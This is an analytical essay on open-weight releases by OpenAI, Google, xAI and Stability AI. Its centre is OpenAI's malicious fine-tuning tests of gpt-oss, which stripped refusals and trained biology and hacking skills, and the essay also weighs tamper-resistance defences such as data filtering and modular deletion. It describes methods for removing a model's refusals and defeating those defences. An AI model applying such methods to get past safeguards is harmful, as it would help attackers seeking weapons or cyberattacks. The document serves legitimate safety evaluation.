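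OpenAI's choice of which models to publish fits the view that danger depends on capability. Within three weeks, it published a model that it rated below High even after trying to make it dangerous through fine-tuning, and kept closed two products that it treated as High. But a company protecting its revenue would have made the same choice. In April, Rao had predicted on purely commercial grounds that OpenAI would release a model that was "big—but not too big", because it could not afford to compete with its own paid models. In its announcement, OpenAI told developers who wanted built-in tools, or a model that could handle more than text, that its paid service was still the best option.

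The High threshold may have limited what OpenAI was willing to publish, but it does not explain why OpenAI kept models below that threshold closed. OpenAI rated o3 below High and did not publish it. It also kept GPT-4o and o1 closed, although gpt-oss-120b beat both of them on health questions. OpenAI could argue that it rated o3 on the assumption that the weights would stay private, and that an attacker who had them might have been able to train the model up to High. That argument is much less plausible for GPT-4o, which is older and generally weaker, although its ability to imitate voices carries a different risk. Revenue is the simplest explanation for most of these decisions.

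The marginal-risk argument partly fits, since R1 and several other strong Chinese models were already available. But OpenAI advertised gpt-oss as pushing forward the frontier of open reasoning models, whereas a developer relying on this argument should be content to match existing open models. In its model card, OpenAI made the narrower claim that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Both claims can hold only if gpt-oss was ahead of other open models at reasoning but not much ahead at anything useful for a biological weapon.

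OpenAI does not always accept marginal-risk reasoning, either. Altman told the bankers that OpenAI was holding back technology for impersonating people, even though he expected some "bad actor" to release it very soon.

Competition and politics best explain the timing. Altman publicly changed his mind days after R1 became famous, and OpenAI wrote its August announcement in the language of American policy. A leader can respond to such pressures whether or not he believes in catastrophic risk, so this explanation is little evidence of what Altman believes.

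The idea that OpenAI published gpt-oss because it believed openness would make catastrophe less likely has less support. Altman had connected open-sourcing with decentralised power in 2023, before R1 made openness fashionable, and the prizes and the untouched reasoning did help safety researchers. But after Altman's 2023 remarks, OpenAI published no open language model for more than two years, and in January 2025 he said that changing its open-source strategy was not its highest priority. If he feared that a few companies would control the most powerful AI, releasing a model about as capable as o4-mini while keeping GPT-5 closed did little to prevent that.

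A developer worried about dangerous capabilities and a developer protecting its revenue would make different decisions about a model that is harmless but lucrative, or a model that is dangerous but would help the company more if its weights were released. OpenAI had faced the first case with GPT-4o and withheld the weights, but by August 2025 it had not yet faced the second.

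## The misuse tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, developers who published a model's weights usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that attackers can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, a process it called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It tested the resulting versions but did not release them.

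OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level of its *Preparedness Framework*, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In its model card, OpenAI answered no to both questions. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack".

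### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI imagined an attacker who understood how to train AI models, could gather specialist data on biology or hacking, and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is large compared with the cost of training gpt-oss itself. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

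The researchers playing the attacker also had advantages that few real attackers would have. They used OpenAI's best training methods, and assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. They made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

The version of gpt-oss without refusals complied with nearly every unsafe request and was otherwise about as capable as before. So if the release was safe, it was because the model's knowledge or abilities were too limited.

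To judge marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: an updated DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It also compared gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse biology questions and, in biology, with scores from human experts.

### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues relied on four main biology tests. The expert scores below come from people with PhDs in relevant fields. Where a test has two expert scores, the higher one is the harder standard.

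| Test | What it measures | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things mostly known to people in the field | 63% or 80% | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% or 54% | Below both expert scores and o3 |
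| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The fine-tuned model answered written biology questions well but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI added training data to address this weakness, but the model still fell short. The researchers created TroubleshootingBench for this study, using 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that nobody could look up online.

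In the paper, fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 only on the tacit knowledge test, but in OpenAI's model card o3 has the highest score on that test. The paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card reports on the released version.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, though often by little. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of R1 on ProtocolQA, and indistinguishable from all three open rivals on the long-form questions. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly better than its open rivals even without the extra biology training. Of these results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the release would not significantly advance open models in biology. Wallace and colleagues conceded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new dangerous capability.

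SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web browsing. The paper describes its performance as similar to o3's, while the model card puts it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The card's assessment also covers longer design tasks and manual attempts by SecureBio's staff to elicit dangerous answers, which may explain the difference.

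SecureBio finished its testing before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI ran its own comparison and found those models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Its conclusion about marginal risk therefore depended partly on the release date. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June, as it first planned, R1 would have been the main comparison and gpt-oss would have looked further ahead. This reasoning is honest, but a developer that uses it can get almost any model approved by waiting for a less cautious developer to release a comparable one.

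### Results in hacking

To test cybersecurity misuse, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or computer to find a hidden piece of text. Extra training slightly improved gpt-oss's score on the professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the version trained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3.

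A real attack on a company takes many steps, so OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which the model had to plan and carry out an attack. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium, and the researchers expected a human professional could solve all five. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. The paper and the model card give conflicting accounts of whether any model succeeded when given hints.

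Most of the failures came from poor time management, poor use of tools and abandoning promising approaches, problems mostly unrelated to hacking. gpt-oss had already had extensive general training in this kind of work, and a little more practice on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems. Web browsing had helped a great deal in biology, but it produced useful information in only 4 per cent of the hacking attempts.

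An attacker can also try the same thing repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts at each professional challenge gpt-oss would need before it had solved 75 per cent of them. They fitted this formula to their results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and with an invented p of 1 per cent, 100 attempts would solve about 63 per cent of the challenges. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones and would solve about 10 per cent.

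The fitted curve gave 367 attempts. This figure is rough because the curve extends far beyond the 12 attempts behind the main scores, and the researchers called their method naive. The 75 per cent target was only an example, with no stated connection to the High level. The researchers thought hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses on its own computers, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden inside a live system.

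### Why OpenAI measured gpt-oss against o3

OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, so if fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. OpenAI could conclude this without specifying exactly where High begins. In biology, o3's performance also gave a rough estimate of what an attacker might get from a closed model by bypassing its refusals.

This reasoning depends on o3 being correctly rated below High. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's methods, described o3 as close to High. It had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore still be close to High. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High by this time, so a comparison with the agent would have helped to show how far gpt-oss was below that level, but o3 was the only closed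 model the researchers used for comparison.

ProtocolQA gave OpenAI the clearest reason to rate its models below High. One outside recommendation was to drop the test from the criteria for High because it covers the problems of real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI refused, arguing that the test measured something the others missed. But the company addressed a related concern by adding TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the models could not have seen in training. Both o3 and gpt-oss also scored below the experts on the new test, which makes it less likely that the finding came from a flaw in ProtocolQA.

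### How much the tests could miss

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but compared it with versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking that it had not fine-tuned in this way. The comparison probably overstated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was, because the other models would most likely have scored higher with the same fine-tuning. This bias therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small.

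Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that some scores had error margins several percentage points wide, which makes a lead of 3 to 5 points hard to interpret. Two of SecureBio's tests had only 101 and 70 questions, so a different selection of questions might have noticeably widened or narrowed the gap.

Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the misuse OpenAI feared. Correcting a faulty laboratory procedure is one of the skills needed to make a weapon, but nobody tested whether amateurs with gpt-oss got further than amateurs without it. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps a novice, and test scores are indirect evidence of that.

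Scores also don't measure how many people will use a model, and two models with equal scores can add very different amounts of risk if many more people have one of them. The researchers listed ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors they had left out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to Kimi K2 that outperformed earlier open models. People downloaded gpt-oss in large numbers, but Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 per cent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period.

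OpenAI left the third category in its framework, AI self-improvement, out of these tests. To reach the High level in that category, a model must be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The researchers thought gpt-oss was far below this level and that a little fine-tuning would not raise it enough. OpenAI's ordinary tests support this view, since o3 and o4-mini outperformed gpt-oss at AI research and software engineering. The omission was reasonable for this model, but it means the study covers misuse and provides little information about the superintelligence that Altman and OpenAI had warned of.

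Attackers will also get better at fine-tuning, while the published weights stay the same. OpenAI tested what its own methods could do in the summer of 2025, and its researchers admitted that others might do better with more data, better tools or the biology documents it had filtered out of training. Newer open models may make this matter less, because an attacker with better methods in 2027 would have little reason to apply them to a model from 2025.

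### A series of small steps

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push open models to High or Critical even if no single release was a clear jump. They argued that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

OpenAI's test for High gives some protection against this, because it should catch any fine-tuned model that reaches High, however small the last step was. But it doesn't help if other developers don't run it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

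Open models have since come close to the High threshold in cybersecurity, at least on some tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Altman was less guarded on X, calling it "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

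Four months later the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 narrow hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level. It was further behind in longer attacks on simulated networks, where it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of a leading closed model from February. AISI estimates that the best open models now trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

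In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to publish by the end of the month (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so this does not show that the model could reliably break into a real company. Still, a year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study had completed an attack on any of the simulated networks unaided, though the study used different networks.

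None of this shows that gpt-oss helped Z.ai or Moonshot. But in August 2026, a developer that judged releases by their marginal risk could cite GLM-5.2 to justify publishing a model just as good at hacking, whereas the open models of a year earlier were well below High.

### Open models that resist harmful training

OpenAI's researchers thought that developers would need new methods to keep releasing open models safely. One possible method is to make a model that stays harmless even when somebody tries to retrain it. Researchers measure this resistance partly in training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

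The usual approach is to train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge or resist later changes, but this has not worked well so far. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

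Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, and in some versions used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Their strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models knew much less about dangerous biology than models trained on unfiltered data, but did equally well on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of harmful training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the other defences withstood.

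OpenAI had also tried filtering, reusing a filter from GPT-4o to roughly halve the text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved in this way. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, but developers rarely publish enough for anyone to check. Halving some sources is milder than removing every document that matches a list, so the two results may not conflict.

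O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant text. A second defence helped, but an attack that combined retraining with supplied text defeated all of their defences. This is a serious weakness for a model like gpt-oss, which can search the web. Browsing and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in OpenAI's own biology version of gpt-oss.

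Models trained on DNA instead of ordinary text have similar problems. The developers of Evo 2, an open biology model, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such filtering slows attackers but doesn't stop them, because they can add public data back. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes evidence that some harmful knowledge may remain in the model anyway.

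Filtering also reduces a model's commercial value, since a model that knows no virology is of little use to a vaccine company. A developer could train a filtered model to publish and a complete one to sell, but training a large model twice is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the network learns from them only some of the time. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the specialist knowledge.

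Roland and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge by comparing the model with an ordinary one partway through training. A score of 0.6 in virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. When all the training data was labelled, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. When only half was labelled, GRAM lowered the score on the removed subjects to 0.60, whereas filtering left it at 0.85. This could be useful in practice, because no filter finds every dangerous document. The researchers think that once specialist material starts collecting in a module, unlabelled documents on the same subject tend to end up there too.

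They suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. The evidence for this use is still limited. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, a small fraction of gpt-oss-120b's. Their attacks trained the models on only about half a million tokens of harmful data, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the removed capabilities.

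Even the best of these defences would probably not have stopped the attacker imagined in OpenAI's study, who had more than a million dollars to spend. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of harmful training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable data could be harder. For now, a developer that wants to publish weights safely has to rely mainly on the model being too weak to do much harm, so it matters how the developer judges this.

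### METR's review and the unpublished pass mark

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its plans for the fine-tuning tests. The reviewers read an early draft and questioned the researchers. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Several of the resulting changes made the tests harder to pass, for example by adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures.

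METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but the table in METR's account adds up to eight. METR had marked six as urgent and considered five of those done. It considered the sixth, a request for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High, only partly done.

OpenAI replied that it makes this decision holistically, considering test results, possible forms of attack and the available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Using judgement is reasonable, since any single test can mislead. But fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts on some tests and lost to them on others, and without the thresholds nobody outside OpenAI can tell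 how close it came to High.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. One example METR gave was a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest reasons and then publishes the result.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI requested one substantial change. It asked METR to remove a comparison between an early draft of the study and the published version, because drafts were confidential. METR had included the comparison when discussing its request for clear criteria. METR says that its conclusions stayed the same, but the removal left outsiders with less information about how the study changed before publication.

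The fine-tuning tests are better evidence that OpenAI's warnings were sincere than the 25-day delay in July. The company's choices are hard to explain if everyone involved thought the danger was just marketing. OpenAI could have looked careful by counting refusals, as other developers did, but it used its best training methods to fine-tune its own model for misuse. It also published unflattering findings, including gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench and the failure of its data filter.

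The testing is easier to explain if the researchers believed in the danger and the executives did not. OpenAI's framework already called for fine-tuning before an open release, so the safety staff could do the work conscientiously whatever Altman thought. The company also had reason to expect gpt-oss to pass, because it had already tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, a model of similar ability, before it gave reviewers the early draft. A company risks little by running a test it expects to pass, but a company that took the danger seriously would also choose a model it expected to be safe.

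OpenAI has not been specific about how the results affected its decision. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In a later version for the ICLR conference, they wrote that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was limited. Neither statement establishes whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release after a bad result.

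OpenAI clearly thought the danger was worth measuring, but it did not publish a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release. It could have announced, for example, that it would keep gpt-oss closed if the fine-tuned model beat the median expert on ProtocolQA. The model did not, so the result would then have shown that OpenAI had met a condition it might have failed.

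## Google, xAI and Stability AI: other developers that warned and published weights

Google, xAI and Stability AI have also released model weights under leaders who warned of catastrophe. Outsiders have no study of these releases like OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, so they have to judge the companies mainly by which models they released and which they withheld.

### Google: small models open, large models closed

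Demis Hassabis's 2016 email to Musk shows that he was worried about open AI before xAI or Stability AI existed, and he later signed the extinction statement. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he guessed that AGI was five to ten years away but gave no odds of catastrophe. The "catastrophic outcomes" under discussion included cyberattacks on energy and water systems. According to TeamDay's interview summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he called the probability of disaster "non-zero" and precise percentages "nonsense", but thought any risk above zero demanded serious resources.

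Hassabis's warnings grew more urgent in 2026. In July, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that progress was outpacing researchers' understanding of it. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have dangerous hacking abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. He added that the big labs' future closed models would be risky too.

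In an interview with Axios (2025), Hassabis called Google a "huge proponent of open science and open source" and said that openness speeds up progress, but he also asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing what others publish. In 2024 he had said that open models were fine for now but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems could act more independently. As a partial answer, he suggested that developers might publish only models about a year behind the frontier, and said that Google was doing roughly this with Gemma.

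Gemma is Google's family of open-weight language models. The largest version had 7 billion parameters in February 2024, 27 billion in June 2024 and again in March 2025, and 31 billion in Gemma 4, which Google released on 2 April 2026. Google has kept its main models, Gemini, closed. According to Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models*, Gemma 4 uses some of the same technology and research as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google launched at the end of 2025. The smallest Gemma 4 models can run on a phone.

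Google trains separate, smaller models and publishes them while the matching Gemini generation is still fairly new, rather than waiting a year and publishing an old Gemini. How far behind Gemma is depends on the comparison, and among open models it is near the front. 4o4-ai, a site that summarised Google's announcement, reports that the largest Gemma 4 ranked third among open models on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. This ranking does not show that Gemma 4 was dangerous, because users' preferences between chatbot answers are a poor measure of a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking.

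Google acknowledged in the technical report for the first Gemma that publishing weights is irreversible. It argued that the release would hardly change the overall risk because people could already get larger and more capable open models. That argument was reasonable for a model with 7 billion parameters, but it is harder to make for one near the top of the open rankings.

Google also published some tests for dangerous abilities. Its Gemma 2 report covers hacking, finding flaws in code, persuasion, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and self-proliferation (the skills a model would need to copy itself and obtain resources without human help). Google judged the models' weapons knowledge to be low. Gemma 3 was better at science, so Google tested whether it could help people make harmful substances and reported a low risk.

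The weapons tests relied largely on closed-ended questions, such as multiple choice. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss suggest that such tests can overstate what a model can do in practice, so a low score is fairly reassuring. But the score applies only to the model as Google made it, before an attacker fine-tunes it or connects it to the web.

#### Why Google publishes Gemma

Google has clear commercial reasons to publish Gemma. Until 2026 it released the models under its own licence, which restricted some uses and which Google could change at will. VentureBeat reported that these terms had pushed many companies towards open models from Mistral or Alibaba. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI had chosen for gpt-oss, and dropped the old clauses on harmful use. *Google releases Gemma 4* (van Weelie, 2026) noted that governments and companies that want to run AI on their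 own systems can now use Gemma 4 without restrictions.

Dropping the harmful-use clauses probably reduced safety only slightly, because a licence won't deter someone planning a biological attack. But the clauses gave Google a legal argument against companies that built harmful products on Gemma, and Google gave that up to make the models easier to adopt.

Google also rents out its own AI chips, called TPUs. In a post for vLLM, a software project for running models, Google's team advertised that Gemma 4 worked on TPUs from the day of its release. Any company that builds on Gemma might rent them, while one that builds on Alibaba's models may have less reason to become a Google customer.

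The same post describes Gemma 4 as built for "agentic workflows", tasks in which a model plans and acts over many steps. This is awkward for Hassabis, who said in 2024 that open models would become dangerous when AI systems became more agentic. He may think a model of this size is still too weak to pose a serious danger. But Google could not use a one-year lag to decide when to stop publishing weights, because the lag measures how far a model is behind others rather than what it can do. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025. Under a one-year rule, Google could have published an equally capable model in July 2026.

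The lag gives defenders time. A year might be enough to fix most of the software flaws a new model can find, but Amodei's objection about biology still applies, since developing a defence against a new virus could take much longer.

Hassabis's proposal for regulation has a similar gap. He wants an American standards body to test frontier models, open or closed, before release, and eventually to keep those that fail off the US market. Smaller models would be exempt. The body would decide which models count as frontier with benchmarks that it updates as AI improves. If it raises the threshold each time the best models improve, an open model just below the threshold in 2028 could be more dangerous than any model the body would have tested in 2026.

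The proposal is still evidence that Hassabis believes his own warnings. It would bind Google's most valuable products, and he wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. We would expect a leader who is competing reluctantly to ask for such rules. His private email of 2016 also matches his public warnings ten years later, and he sent it when Google had no open language model to defend. Google's releases are consistent with Hassabis thinking that only stronger models are dangerous while working for a company that profits from publishing weaker ones. He might instead not believe the warnings, which would also explain the releases but not the email or his request for binding tests.

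### xAI: old models open, after a delay

Elon Musk has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20 per cent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The figure is imprecise because some people who give such estimates mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, calls such numbers wild guesses. Musk repeated the warning under oath in April 2026, when he told the jury in his case against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all", Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune.

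Musk's actions in 2023 are harder to reconcile with his warnings than anything he has published since. In a data disclosure attached to its December 2025 risk policy, xAI (2025) says it was founded in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter that Musk signed. The company says it began training its first model, Grok-1, in about August, when the six-month pause would still have been running.

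Musk did not break the letter's terms, because they covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and Grok-1 was weaker. Still, starting a competitor while asking the leading labs to wait is what one would expect from somebody who wanted time to catch up, and also from somebody who thought AI was dangerous in other people's hands and safer in his own. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that, at the trial, questions from OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt implied that Musk's safety concerns became sharper whenever someone else was in charge. When Musk's lawyer told the judge that extinction was a real risk, she replied, "I believe that you believe that", and called it ironic that Musk was developing the same technology, according to Piedmont Exedra.

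#### Grok-1 and the lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024. On 11 March he announced that xAI would open-source Grok that week. The Hindu reported that he called OpenAI a "lie" in the same exchange. xAI released the weights on 17 March.

Grok-1, which xAI released under the Apache 2.0 licence, has 314 billion parameters and uses about a quarter of them for each word or piece of a word. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, estimated that running the model would take about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, or four high-end chips, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs only one such chip. Most amateurs could not run Grok-1, but the well-funded attacker OpenAI later imagined could.

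xAI published the raw model from October 2023, which it had not fine-tuned for any particular task. It had not yet trained the model to refuse requests, so attackers had no such training to undo.

Grok-1 was also close to xAI's best model. The company had launched it as a product about four months earlier, and announced the stronger Grok-1.5 eleven days after publishing the weights. xAI gave away more with this release than Musk had with any of his others. But other developers were ahead of xAI. In the company's own tests, Grok-1 scored between GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and GPT-4. If Musk feared only models more powerful than GPT-4, as the pause letter implied, he could publish Grok-1 without contradicting himself.

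Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI best explains the timing of the Grok-1 release. He was accusing OpenAI of secrecy while his own company, xAI, kept its chatbot closed, and OpenAI had just published emails suggesting that he had once agreed to less openness. Releasing Grok-1 made his accusation easier to defend. Since this motive is unrelated to how dangerous the weights are, the release is weak evidence of whether Musk believed his own warnings.

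#### Grok 2.5 and the promised Grok 3

xAI published no more weights for its main models for over a year. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, every model since Grok-1 was still closed, and Futurism called Musk's position hypocritical. The next release came in August 2025, less than three weeks after gpt-oss. Musk announced that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was now open source and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, as quoted in BetaNews' *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*.

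By then xAI was already offering Grok 4, and Grok 2.5 also trailed other companies' open models. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* listed four Chinese families, including Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, as the leading open models at the time. The marginal-risk argument is stronger for Grok 2.5 than for gpt-oss or Gemma 4, because an attacker who wanted a capable open model had several better choices.

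Grok 2's licence was stricter than Grok-1's. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, researchers and non-commercial users can use the model for free, commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use it to train another large AI model. The last rule protects xAI against competitors. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* reports that xAI also withheld its training code and gave no information about its training data. So xAI protected its business more carefully than it had with Grok-1, even though Grok 2 was a year old.

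The open release of Grok 3 was due around February 2026. That month, Musk answered "Yes" when asked on X whether xAI would still make the model openly available, TechBriefly (2026) reported. At the trial in April, he confirmed under questioning by Savitt that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models. The Grok 3 weights still seem not to have appeared a year after the promise, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, which summarises complaints on Reddit.

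xAI seems more likely to have held back Grok 3 for commercial reasons, or through simple neglect, than out of concern that it was more dangerous than Grok 2.5. Musk had set the release date himself and confirmed the plan without attaching any safety condition. If Grok 4 was built largely on Grok 3, publishing the older model would reveal much of the newer one. xAI's data disclosure gives the same approximate starting date, September 2024, for the training of both models.

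#### What xAI's risk policy leaves out

xAI had no published risk policy when it released Grok-1. In February 2025, xAI (2025) issued a draft that would apply only to future models not yet in development. Grok 2.5 was already finished and Grok 4 already in training, so the draft covered neither. The company promised a new version within three months and dated the next one 20 August, days before it published Grok 2.5.

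In that version, xAI (2025) defines a catastrophic misuse event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This is a lower bar than OpenAI's for severe harm. xAI worked with SecureBio and other specialists to list the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its models should refuse to help with. It also describes filters that check users' conversations for these subjects, and says it may ban accounts or shut down a model in an emergency.

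These precautions are sensible for a chatbot running on xAI's own computers, but almost none of them works on a downloaded copy. The policy does not mention open weights, even though xAI was about to publish some.

xAI did publish pass marks, which OpenAI had refused to do for gpt-oss. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But this measures how often the model refuses, so it says nothing about what happens after fine-tuning.

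The policy's other pass mark, for loss of control, is a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. That is a lenient threshold for a company whose founder puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five, though xAI planned to add other tests.

Later versions of xAI's policy still contain no rule for open releases. In December 2025 xAI adjusted its definition of catastrophe to match a new California law and added that it encrypts its weights to prevent theft. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) says its safeguards account for a model's "release and distribution strategy", without explaining how, and promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable. An employee could cite these statements to argue against publishing dangerous weights, but the policy does not settle whether xAI could publish them.

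xAI protects its current models from theft and publishes its old ones, and the two policies are compatible. But a company that believed a stolen model could cause a catastrophe would need a way to judge when an old model was safe to release. Age alone does not make a model safer, yet xAI has described no other test, and Musk has treated openness as a matter of schedule.

### Stability AI: the best model open at once

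Stability AI, a London start-up led by Emad Mostaque, published Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. Stability supplied much of the computing power, while academics in Munich and the company Runway did much of the research. The best-known alternatives were OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which was still available only by invitation, and Google's Imagen, which was unreleased. Stable Diffusion came close to their quality and ran on an ordinary gaming computer.

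Mostaque did not reserve a better version for paying customers, so Stability AI held back less than Google, xAI or OpenAI. Six weeks later, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a language model before Stability AI did.

However, somebody who feared extinction could have published Stable Diffusion without inconsistency. An image generator can't plan an attack or explain how to grow a virus, and nobody expects it to escape human control. People have used Stable Diffusion to make fake sexual images of real people and images of child abuse. These harms are grave and were predictable, but they are far from the kind of catastrophe Mostaque later warned of.

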